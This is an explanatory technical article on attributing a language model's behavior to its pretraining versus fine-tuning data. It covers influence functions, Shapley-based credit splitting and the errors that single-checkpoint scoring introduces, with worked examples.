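# Attributing Fine-Tuned Model Behavior to Pretraining Versus Fine-Tuning Data

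## How language models are trained in stages, and what data attribution asks

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on its training examples. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, go through several rounds of training on very different data. The first round, pretraining, uses trillions of words of general text. Later rounds, loosely called fine-tuning, use far smaller sets of example conversations, ranked answers and graded attempts. Attribution for these models therefore also involves determining how much of a behavior comes from the pretraining data and how much from the fine-tuning data.

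An assistant may tell upset users that their feelings are valid. It could have learned the phrase from the web, where it is common in advice columns and on support forums. It could also have learned it from the example conversations that developers collect to show how an assistant should answer, or from a later training round in which graders preferred warm replies. Developers might try a different fix for each source. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied a version of the open model Olmo 3 that was fine-tuned with little compute. They deleted the example conversations that looked most responsible and trained again, but the model validated feelings as much as before.

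### The stages, with Olmo 3 as the example

Most developers publish only a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 for every training stage, which is why so much attribution research uses it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pipeline.

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters, about 7 billion in the smaller Olmo 3 and 32 billion in the larger. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the parameters determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient is a second list,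 with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training.

Pretraining applies that procedure to general text. For Olmo 3, this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Midtraining continues with the same loss on a smaller, more selective mix, which for Olmo 3 is called Dolmino and has about 100 billion tokens. It combines the best of the pretraining documents with math and code problems, question answering and instruction following. During midtraining, the 32B model's score on Ettinger and colleagues' math benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7. They also included instruction data and written-out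 reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so it has trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before it is trained to be an assistant. A further stage on long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7B model, 100 billion for the 32B) completes the base model.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the answers in example conversations. The Dolci Think SFT set for the 7B model has 2,268,468 examples. About two thirds are math and code, and about 4% concern safety. Other language models wrote most of the answers. The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. The interpretability company Goodfire counts roughly 260,000 such pairs in the Dolci preference data. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model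 writes attempts at a task, which a program or a grading model scores, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues ran 750 steps of this for the first 32B reasoning model and later extended the run to 2,300. The term "training data" applies more loosely here than in the other stages, because developers supply the prompts and the scoring while the model produces the text.

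### A question about a counterfactual

Attribution research makes the question "which data made the assistant say this?" precise by stating it as a counterfactual: how would the probability of the behavior differ if certain examples had been missing from the training data, or had been given more or less weight? Resemblance to the output does not establish influence, since a forum post that contains "your feelings are valid" word for word may have changed nothing. The documents that did affect the probability may be on other subjects.

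Even the counterfactual form of the question leaves open which change to the data is meant. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing part of the whole mixture, and points out that an estimate for one of these interventions does not support conclusions about another. It also warns that data that helped form an ability in the past may add nothing if a developer supplies more of it now.

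The direct way to answer is to leave one document out, train again and compare the two models. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or 2.75 million dollars at two dollars per processor-hour. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining collection, Dolma 3, at about 1.26 billion documents. Retraining once for each document would therefore cost about 3.5 quadrillion dollars. Even one rerun per document would not be enough, because two training runs on identical data differ if the random seed or the order of the examples differs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness.

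Interactions between documents make attribution harder. Two documents that teach the same thing can each appear to have no effect, because deleting either one leaves the other in place. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, handles this by averaging over all possible subsets of the data, which requires 2 to the power N training runs for N documents. Practical methods do not compute this average. They usually assume that removing a group of examples has roughly the summed effect of removing its members one by one, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution.

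### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the estimate for a single stage of training.

Write J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples when the parameters are θ, and L(z, θ) for the loss on one example z. Give z a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize

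J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary trained model. Setting ε = −1/N cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second leaves the example's gradient:

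H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Finally, let f be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of "your feelings are valid" after a sad message. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The example's gradient, ∇L(z), is the push that z exerts on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is small where the average loss curves steeply, because many other examples hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose z has a gradient of 1 for each of two parameters that do not interact, and the curvature is 100 for one and 0.1 for the other. Per unit of extra weight on z, the first moves by 0.01 and the second by 10. The last factor, ∇f, is the sensitivity of the behavior to each parameter, so a document with a large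 gradient can still have no influence if it moves only parameters that the behavior does not depend on. A positive result means that more weight on z makes the behavior more likely, and multiplying the result by −1/N gives the predicted effect of deleting z.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss, which is not true of large networks. Developers stop training well before convergence, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the Hessian may have no inverse or may have downward curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never has downward curvature (the Gauss-Newton Hessian) and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. The modified formula approximates the effect of nudging the finished model toward or away from z while penalizing any departure from its present outputs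 and parameters, which is a more local change than retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which for 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many for any computer to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian in three steps. It first treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the block has roughly 280 trillion entries, but the two small matrices have about 34 million in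 total, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximate block. Finally, EK-FAC corrects the approximation by keeping the directions given by the small matrices but remeasuring the curvature along each one from data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They compute ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once for each behavior, after which each candidate document requires only one gradient and one multiplication.

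### Why the stage matters to a developer

Suppose the developer of Olmo 3 wants the assistant to stop validating feelings. If the habit comes from the SFT conversations, the developer can edit them and repeat post-training, which took about nine of the 56 days for the 32B model. If it comes from the pretraining corpus, fixing it at the source means changing the corpus and running all of the training again. If it comes from reinforcement learning, because the grader scores sympathetic answers higher, the developer has to change the reward, and deleting documents won't help. A repair aimed at the wrong stage is wasted work. Rosser and Lee suspect that, in their own case, fine-tuning mostly brought out assistant habits that the model already had from midtraining.

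The same uncertainty applies to safety training. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, covers only pretrained models. It describes fine-tuning as the more exciting next target because alignment methods train models on a variety of objectives, any of which could have surprising consequences.

### Gradient attribution over pretraining corpora in late 2026

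Scoring an entire pretraining corpus is possible, at least for a corpus of moderate size. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of theirs. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored all of C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on it. Their method, TrackStar, computes one gradient per passage, scales down the entries for parameters whose gradients are usually large, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximation of the inverse Hessian that takes little compute, and scales every vector to length one. The stored vectors fill 87 terabytes. Scoring the corpus for a new query then requires only computing the query's gradient and comparing it with the stored vectors.

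Chang and colleagues tested the top-ranked passages on factual questions by training the finished model for one extra step on each. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, against 0.83% for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Many of the passages TrackStar found mention only one of the two names involved, or make a certain kind of answer more likely in general. The documents that change a model's answers are therefore often not the ones a human reader would pick as the source, and the top of an influence ranking may not look sensible to a developer who inspects it.

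Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, has more than thirty times as many tokens as C4, and researchers have scored only a sample of it. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied TrackStar to about 5.68 million documents, fewer than one in two hundred, and added up the scores within 576 categories of topic and format, according to Ai2. Answers on a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. To check this, the team made the model unlearn the most influential literature documents, and its social-reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Totals by category are less specific than a list of influential documents, but probably more reliable.

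Controlled tests from 2026 give reason for caution about the individual scores. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times to test how well each method predicts real changes. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, which has to differentiate through every step of the training run, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. So far, only the weaker methods have reached pretraining scale. Rerunning a large pretraining run 400 times is too expensive, so there is no equivalent figure for large-scale pretraining, the setting that matters most.

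Sindlinger and colleagues retrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of pretraining data after removing every sentence that showed a given grammatical construction or supported a given fact. They confirmed which abilities disappeared, then checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. On average, the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact.

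Attribution is difficult partly because pretraining corpora contain so much repetition. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. They attribute much of the failure to the loss. When the model already gives a token probability p, the usual loss scales that token's gradient by 1 − p, so the tokens it has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. This is encouraging, but invented facts are a far simpler target for attribution than the way a model speaks to people who are upset.

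Each of these studies scores data from one training stage. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues listed the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning as an open problem. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) is among the later papers that give formulas to estimate how a pretraining document affects the model after fine-tuning.

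## What it means to split credit between two stages

Suppose a developer wants to know how much of an assistant's habit of validating feelings is due to pretraining. The developer picks out two sets of data, the advice columns and support-forum pages in the pretraining corpus and the sympathetic example conversations in the fine-tuning data. The developer then trains four models that differ only in whether their training data includes both sets, neither, only the first, or only the second, and counts how often each model tells an upset user that their feelings are valid. The numbers that follow are invented.

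| | Without the conversations | With the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the forum pages | 2% | 10% |
| With the forum pages | 5% | 60% |

Together the two sets raise the rate by 58 points. Removing the forum pages from the full recipe lowers the rate from 60% to 10%, so their leave-one-out credit is 50 points. Removing the conversations instead lowers it to 5%, for a credit of 55 points. The two credits sum to 105 points, nearly twice the actual rise, because most of the rise requires both sets and is therefore counted in both credits.

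The part that both calculations count is the interaction. On their own the pages add 3 points and the conversations add 8, so if the effects simply added up, the model with both would validate feelings 13% of the time. The interaction is the other 47 points:

60 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 47.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) starts from a case without this difficulty. Physicists can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, since each force follows from its own law. The forces also add, so neither one's contribution depends on the other. In the invented example, by contrast, the forum pages add 3 points or 50, depending on whether the conversations are present.

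The same numbers appear if the developer adds the sets one at a time. With the pages first, the pages get 3 points and the conversations 55. With the conversations first, the conversations get 8 and the pages 50. The Shapley value averages over the two orders:

- pages: (3 + 50) / 2 = 26.5
- conversations: (55 + 8) / 2 = 31.5

These do sum to 58. The calculation gives each set what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. Different ways of counting suit different decisions.

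| Credit | Pages | Conversations | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 50 | 55 | How far would the rate fall if the developer deleted this set and kept the other? |
| Pages first | 3 | 55 | What do the conversations add for a developer who already has the pages? |
| Conversations first | 50 | 8 | What do the pages add for a developer who already has the conversations? |
| Interaction | 47, shared | 47, shared | How much does the effect of one set depend on the other? |
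| Shapley | 26.5 | 31.5 | How could one divide payment or blame so that the shares sum to the total? |

No training run would produce a change of 26.5 points. A developer deciding what to delete should therefore use the leave-one-out figures, even though they don't sum to the total.

### Behavior that needs both stages

Epidemiologists have the same four-way table for smoking and asbestos. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, ask how to divide responsibility when a worker exposed to both gets lung cancer. They use lung cancer rates of 0.12% for workers with neither exposure, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both. By the legal "but-for" test, about 85% of the cancers in workers with both exposures would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79% would not have occurred without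 asbestos. The two shares again add up to far more than 100%.

Luo and colleagues sort the cases into types. Some cancers need both exposures, some would follow from either one, some depend on one exposure only, and some would have happened anyway. The four rates do not fix the number of each type, but they do limit it, provided that neither exposure ever prevents a cancer. The same bounds apply to the invented example if each answer counts as a case. Of every 100 answers from the full model, 60 validate the user's feelings. Between 47 and 50 of those needed both data sets, 5 to 8 needed only the conversations, at most 3 needed only the pages, at most 3 would have followed from either set, and 2 would have occurred regardless. (The proviso often fails for language models, since developers use safety training precisely to prevent behavior.)

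Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally between the two causes in cases that need both and in cases where either would have been enough. This assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to the worker's background risk. Their formula divides the Shapley split by the rate under both exposures. In the invented example, it assigns 44% to the pages, 52.5% to the conversations and about 3% to neither.

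The equal split comes from a rule that treats active causes alike, and no measurement could confirm or refute it. Other rules are in use. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which the UK Supreme Court held occupational asbestos fully responsible for a mesothelioma, although that exposure had raised the risk by only about 18% over the background exposure. Removing either data set would have prevented the 47 or more answers that needed both, and there is no further fact about which set was responsible.

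### Taught and elicited

Researchers often say that fine-tuning "elicits" a behavior instead of teaching it. In the four models, the conversations add 8 points when the forum pages are absent, and we can count these points as taught. The conversations add 55 points when the pages are present, and we can count the extra 47 as elicited because they depend on the pages.

The table is equally consistent with the opposite reading, that the conversations taught the behavior and the pages only made that teaching effective. The pages add 50 points with the conversations and 3 without. The choice between the two readings depends on whether the model could already produce the behavior before fine-tuning. To find out, a developer could look for a prompt that brings it out of the base model, or fine-tune the base model on conversations that never validate anyone's feelings. If the behavior appears anyway,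 "elicited" is the right word. If it does not, each dataset may have supplied a necessary part. For instance, the pages may have supplied the phrase, and the conversations the occasion for using it. In that case, neither "taught" nor "elicited" fits well.

There is some theoretical reason to expect large interactions. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified learner that goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability p, the learner earns a reward for T decisions with probability p to the power T. With six decisions, that probability is 1.6% when p is 0.5 and 53% when p is 0.9. The learner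 therefore learns a great deal or almost nothing from the same tasks and scoring, depending on its earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the initial period of reinforcement learning in which the learner made no progress, and Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on grade-school math problems. Better pretraining also reduced the damage from wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning. But the learner's pretrained features stay frozen through the later stages, so fine-tuning could not have taught new ones. The analysis shows how interactions can arise, but it can't settle how often real fine-tuning only elicits abilities the model already has.

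### Fairness conditions when the stages have a fixed order

The argument for the Shapley value is that it meets a set of conditions for fair division. Shapley, in *A value for n-person games* (1953), derived it from three axioms, assuming that a game can be adequately described by a function that gives one number to each set of players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to machine learning, with sources of data as the players and the trained model's performance as the number. They require that a source that never changes performance gets zero credit, that two sources that make the same difference to every subset of the others get equal credit (symmetry), and that credits add when performance is a sum of separate scores (linearity). *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) also lists efficiency, which requires the credits to sum to the total. Only the Shapley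 value meets all four conditions. Leave-one-out credit fails efficiency in the invented example, where the credits sum to 105 points but the total is 58.

Symmetry is the condition that may not suit training stages, because pretraining always comes first. One could instead credit each stage with what it added when it ran, which is 3 points for the pages and 55 for the conversations. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that assigning credit by one fixed order can satisfy the other conditions and still break symmetry. In its example, three factors have an effect only together, and the last one gets all the credit. Advertisers do something similar when they credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked on, even if an earlier one had made the customer receptive.

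Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, defend the fixed order. Under their rule, Asymmetric Data Shapley, each stage receives what it adds to the stages before it, and symmetry applies only among data sets within a stage. They object that the ordinary Shapley value depends on combinations that never occur in the pipeline. For a split between all of pretraining and all of fine-tuning, "fine-tuning only" would mean training a randomly initialized network on example conversations, a model that nobody would build. Yet that model's result can still determine which stage gets more credit. If the 10% in the table were 2%, the Shapley split would change from 26.5 for pretraining and 31.5 for fine-tuning to 30.5 and 27.5. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes an older version of the value for players who must join in a certain order.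 That version also gives up the usual symmetry condition, because the condition needs every combination to be feasible.

The objection is strong for whole stages but weak for selected data within them. All four models in the table can be trained with their stages in the normal order, and "conversations first" describes only the order of the subtraction. A symmetric split is therefore usable for selected data. Fixed-order credits are also easy to misread. The pages receive 3 points because they added that much before the conversations were included, but deleting them now would lower the rate by 50 points. Zheng and colleagues prove that swapping two adjacent groups in the order moves exactly their interaction, here 47 points, from one group's credit to the other's.

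Their rule also has an awkward consequence for payment. In one of their examples, two suppliers provide identical data, which the developer uses at successive stages. The data add 5 units of performance at the first stage and 1 at the second. The second supplier is paid a fifth as much for the same data because the developer used its delivery later. That is reasonable if payment should follow what each delivery added, but it is not obviously fair.

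### Whether the later data change too

A developer who removes the forum pages must also decide whether to rerun the later stages on the same data or rerun the whole process and let the later data change. The choice may matter little for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, because other models generated most of the answers. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the data are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generates them.

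Suppose the 10% in the table comes from a rerun on the old files, including recorded attempts from the original reinforcement learning. If the model writes new attempts instead, fewer of them will be sympathetic, so the grader will have fewer to reward, and the rate might end at 6%. Removing the pages then lowers the rate by 54 points, 4 of which come from the changed data. Or the staff might notice that the new model sounds cold and collect more warm conversations, bringing the rate back up to 40%. Removing the pages then lowers it by only 20 points. Rerunning on fixed data isolates the effect of what the pages left in the parameters. Someone who intends to change the corpus needs the estimate with regenerated data.

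Regenerated data also undermine the four-way table. Luo and colleagues assume that neither cause affects the other, which is plausible for smoking and asbestos. But if the pages help determine what the later data contain, the "conversations only" cell could hold either the data from the original run or the data that a model without the pages would have produced.

Zheng and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the model affects the choice of its own later data. In each of 30 rounds, they used a selection rule to estimate how much each of three sets of 50 product ratings would improve the current checkpoint, then bought one set and fine-tuned the model on it. The candidates and the starting model were the same for every rule, but the checkpoints diverged as the rules selected different sets. Selection by Shapley value within each round gave lower final error than selection by leave-one-out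 for all four base models. They attribute this partly to overlap among the candidates, which leave-one-out handles poorly, and partly to the effects of bad early purchases carrying over into later rounds. Changing the first purchase while keeping the other 29 the same would miss any effect of the first purchase on the later choices.

### Random seeds and the choice of measurement

Each percentage in the table should be an average over training runs, since Matlin and colleagues define the effect of removing a document over the randomness of training. Noise is a bigger problem for interactions than for simple differences. Suppose the rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 points in every cell. With one independent run per cell, the standard error is about 7 points for a leave-one-out estimate and 10 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard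 error to 2 points would take 25 runs per cell, or 100 in all. Developers can save money by pretraining once with the pages and once without, then repeating only the fine-tuning, but those repeats don't measure how much pretraining varies.

An average across training runs can also hide what happened in a particular model. A rate of 60% could mean that every model validates feelings in 60% of its answers, or that six models in ten always do and the rest never do. In the second case, the credits describe the training recipe but may not describe the model the developer released.

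The split also depends on the scale used to measure the behavior. In percentage points, the interaction is 81% of the total effect. Many researchers would instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the behavior divided by the probability of its absence. With no interaction on that scale, the model trained on both sets would validate feelings about 22% of the time, compared with 13% if there were no interaction in percentage points. The interaction is then 39% of the total effect, although the data and models are the same. Ghorbani and Zou make the general point that data have value only relative to a learning algorithm, a performance measure and the rest of the training set.

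The behavior is hardest to measure when the comparison removes fine-tuning altogether, because that leaves a base model. Given a message from an upset user, a base model may continue the message or write an unrelated forum post, and the developer will record no validation. The 5% in the table could therefore be low more because the model is unfamiliar with the conversation format than because it lacks the habit of validating. Suppose a few sample dialogues placed before the message raise that 5% to 40% without changing the other three rates. The leave-one-out credit of fine-tuning then drops from 55 points to 20, and the Shapley split becomes 44 points for pretraining and 14 for fine-tuning. Matlin and colleagues give a related warning that benchmark accuracy close to chance limits what attribution can find. A low score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning taught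 the behavior, unless the developer has also tried other prompts.

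## Why scores from a single checkpoint misassign credit

Training the four models in the invented table would mean running pretraining twice, so developers would rather divide the credit using only the model they already have. The simplest way is to reuse the influence function for a single stage. A developer takes one checkpoint, the finished assistant, and computes all gradients and curvature there, for pretraining documents as well as example conversations. Bao and colleagues, in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, call this the naive approach. In the notation used earlier, with θ_ft for the fine-tuned parameters, the score of a pretraining document z is

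naive score of z = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ H(θ_ft)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_ft).

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the parameters minimize a loss that includes z. Fine-tuned parameters come from a different loss on different data, and z had its effect before fine-tuning began. The naive formula accounts for neither fact.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the behavior f is θ itself. Each pretraining example is a number a with loss ½(θ − a)², so its gradient is θ − a and its curvature is 1. The examples average to 1, and pretraining ends at θ = 1. If one example gets a small extra weight ε, measured as a fraction of the whole corpus, the minimum moves by ε(a − 1). For an example at 0.7, this is a change of −0.3 per unit of ε, which is negative because the example is below the average.

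Fine-tuning then takes 10 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the loss ½θ². Each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so the final parameter is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. Any earlier shift in θ shrinks by the same factor, and the true effect of more weight on the example is

0.349 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.105.

The naive score uses the gradient at the final parameter. The curvature is 1, so the score is

−(0.349 − 0.7) = +0.351.

The score has the wrong sign and is more than three times too large. Fine-tuning has taken the parameter below 0.7, so one more training step on the example would now raise it. The score estimates the effect of that extra step, which differs from the effect the example had during pretraining.

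| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameter | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| Pretraining example at 0.7, true effect | −0.105 | −0.0015 |
| Pretraining example at 0.7, naive score | +0.351 | +0.695 |
| All fine-tuning data, true effect | −0.387 | −0.029 |
| All fine-tuning data, single-checkpoint score | −0.349 | −0.005 |

After 50 steps, the pretraining example has almost no effect left, but its score has nearly doubled. The score of the fine-tuning data has dropped almost to zero, although removing those data would return the parameter from 0.005 to 1. Going by the scores, the pretraining example has about 135 times as much influence as all the fine-tuning data. The true effects put the fine-tuning data ahead by a factor of about 19. (Even the true effects understate what fine-tuning did, since they describe slight changes in weight, and a little more fine-tuning changes little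 once the parameter is close to its target.)

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si et al., 2020) describes the limiting case, in which pretraining has no influence on the fine-tuned model. This happens when the fine-tuning loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has only one minimum, and the model reaches it from any starting point. In the example, the true effect of the pretraining example would fall to zero while its naive score approached 0.7.

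Real fine-tuning losses are not convex, and Chen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to settle in a minimum near its starting point. How much of a pretraining document's effect survives depends on the direction in which the document moved the parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive the general form of the factor 0.9¹⁰ in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Over K steps with learning rate η, an earlier shift along a direction of curvature σ shrinks to about (1 − ησ)ᴷ of its original size. After 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, 0.5% of the shift remains where the curvature is 1, and 95% remains where it is 0.01. Fine-tuning can therefore erase what pretraining contributed to behavior that the fine-tuning conversations strongly constrain, while leaving its other contributions nearly intact.

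### Gradients that record what the model forgot

Fine-tuning usually moves a model further from the minimum of the pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, each on up to 30 million tokens from one of 12 domains. The models' loss on pretraining text rose throughout fine-tuning. The increase was larger for smaller models and larger fine-tuning sets. The formula they fitted for scientific papers implies that fine-tuning on 30 million tokens raises the pretraining loss by about 0.7 in the smallest model and 0.1 in the largest.

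Part of each pretraining document's gradient at the final checkpoint therefore points back toward the behavior that fine-tuning displaced. Suppose fine-tuning trains an assistant not to be sarcastic. Sarcastic forum threads become harder for the model to predict, so their gradients grow. If sarcasm and sympathy depend on some of the same parameters, these threads will get large negative scores for "your feelings are valid," even if they barely affected that phrase during pretraining.

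The influence of training data can reverse even when the dataset stays the same, and a score from the last checkpoint does not show these earlier changes. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to predict the features of plants and animals. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the data on dogs improved its predictions about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same data made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog example gave the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed single examples for short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence.

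### Curvature from the wrong loss and missing output layers

The Hessian of the fine-tuning loss measures how strongly the conversations constrain each parameter, not how strongly the other pretraining documents do. The two can differ greatly on subjects that the corpus covers well and the conversations never mention. If the curvature along some direction is 10 for pretraining and 0.01 for fine-tuning, the naive formula multiplies the document's gradient by 100 when it should multiply it by 0.1. Damping limits such errors but makes the result depend on the developer's choice of damping constant. The one-parameter example avoids this problem only because both of its losses have a curvature of 1.

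A developer could instead compute the Hessian on both datasets together. Bae and colleagues object that this assumes the final parameters are optimal for both, which is false if the model has forgotten some of its earlier data. In their tests on image classifiers trained on two datasets in sequence, this approach predicted the effect of removing first-stage data less well than their own method, which treats the stages separately.

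The naive score is sometimes undefined. For example, a developer may turn a language model into a classifier of harmful requests by replacing the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces only two scores. The resulting model assigns no probability to the next token, so a pretraining document has no loss at θ_ft and therefore no gradient. Bao and colleagues consider the naive formula valid only if the fine-tuned model has the same kind of output as the pretrained one, as chat assistants normally do.

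### Small gradients and mismatched scales

The single-checkpoint score of the fine-tuning data fell almost to zero in the example because the model had fitted those data so well. In language models, the factor 1 − p in each token's gradient has the same effect. A token in an example conversation that the model predicts with probability 0.99 keeps 1% of its gradient, while a pretraining token with probability 0.3 keeps 70%. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. In one case from Yu and colleagues, a document that had taught the model the fact in question rose from 582nd out of 1,000 to first when they removed the factor. In a comparison between stages, the penalty shifts credit away from the data the model has learned best. After several passes over a small set of conversations, those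 will often be the fine-tuning data.

One remedy is to scale all gradients to length one before comparing them. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this approach but notes that the size of a gradient has a significant effect on training. Scaling makes well-fitted examples easier to find but discards information about how far each example moved the model, so adding up the scaled scores for each stage won't give that stage's share of the credit.

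The stages also differ in length, learning rate and amount of data. In the approximation that Bae and colleagues derive, an example's effect along a nearly flat direction is proportional to its gradient times

ηK / N,

where η is the learning rate, K the number of steps and N the number of examples in the stage. Doubling the learning rate doubles the effect, and spreading the same steps over ten times as many documents cuts each document's effect to a tenth. Along steep directions, η and K drop out because training has already converged there. No single conversion factor can put the scores from two stages on one scale, since the right factor differs by direction.

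Dataset size alone can greatly change how influential an example appears. Olmo 3's pretraining collection has roughly 550 times as many documents as the 7B model's SFT set has conversations. If a developer predicts the effect of deleting an example by dividing its score by the size of its dataset, a conversation comes out roughly 550 times as influential as a pretraining document with the same score.

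Comparisons are difficult even within pretraining. To address this, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the final pretrained model as a common reference and estimates how strongly different kinds of text move the parameters toward it. Literature was more influential early in training, while science and technical text became increasingly influential later. Because this reference comes from the end of pretraining, the method doesn't put pretraining and fine-tuning on a common scale.

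### When the naive score still ranks documents usefully

Scores can have the wrong sign and size and still rank documents correctly. In the one-parameter example, the naive score is a − 0.349 and the true effect is 0.349 × (a − 1). Both rise with a, so the ranking is correct even though the score has the wrong sign for every example between 0.349 and 1. Subtracting the average score, 0.651, changes the score of the example at 0.7 from +0.351 to −0.3. The new score has the right sign and matches the example's effect on the pretrained parameter, but it ignores the shrinkage during fine-tuning.

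Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, make a more general argument for parameters close to a minimum. They give one example more weight and then take a Newton step, which uses both the gradient and the curvature. The parameters move by approximately a constant, the same for every example, plus a part that the influence function captures. They drop a term that multiplies the extra weight by the leftover gradient of the average loss to get this result. In the one-parameter example, that term is −0.651, and omitting it gives the score the wrong sign. The term is the same for every example there because all have the same curvature. In a real network, curvature differs between documents, so omitting the term can also change their order when the leftover gradient is large.

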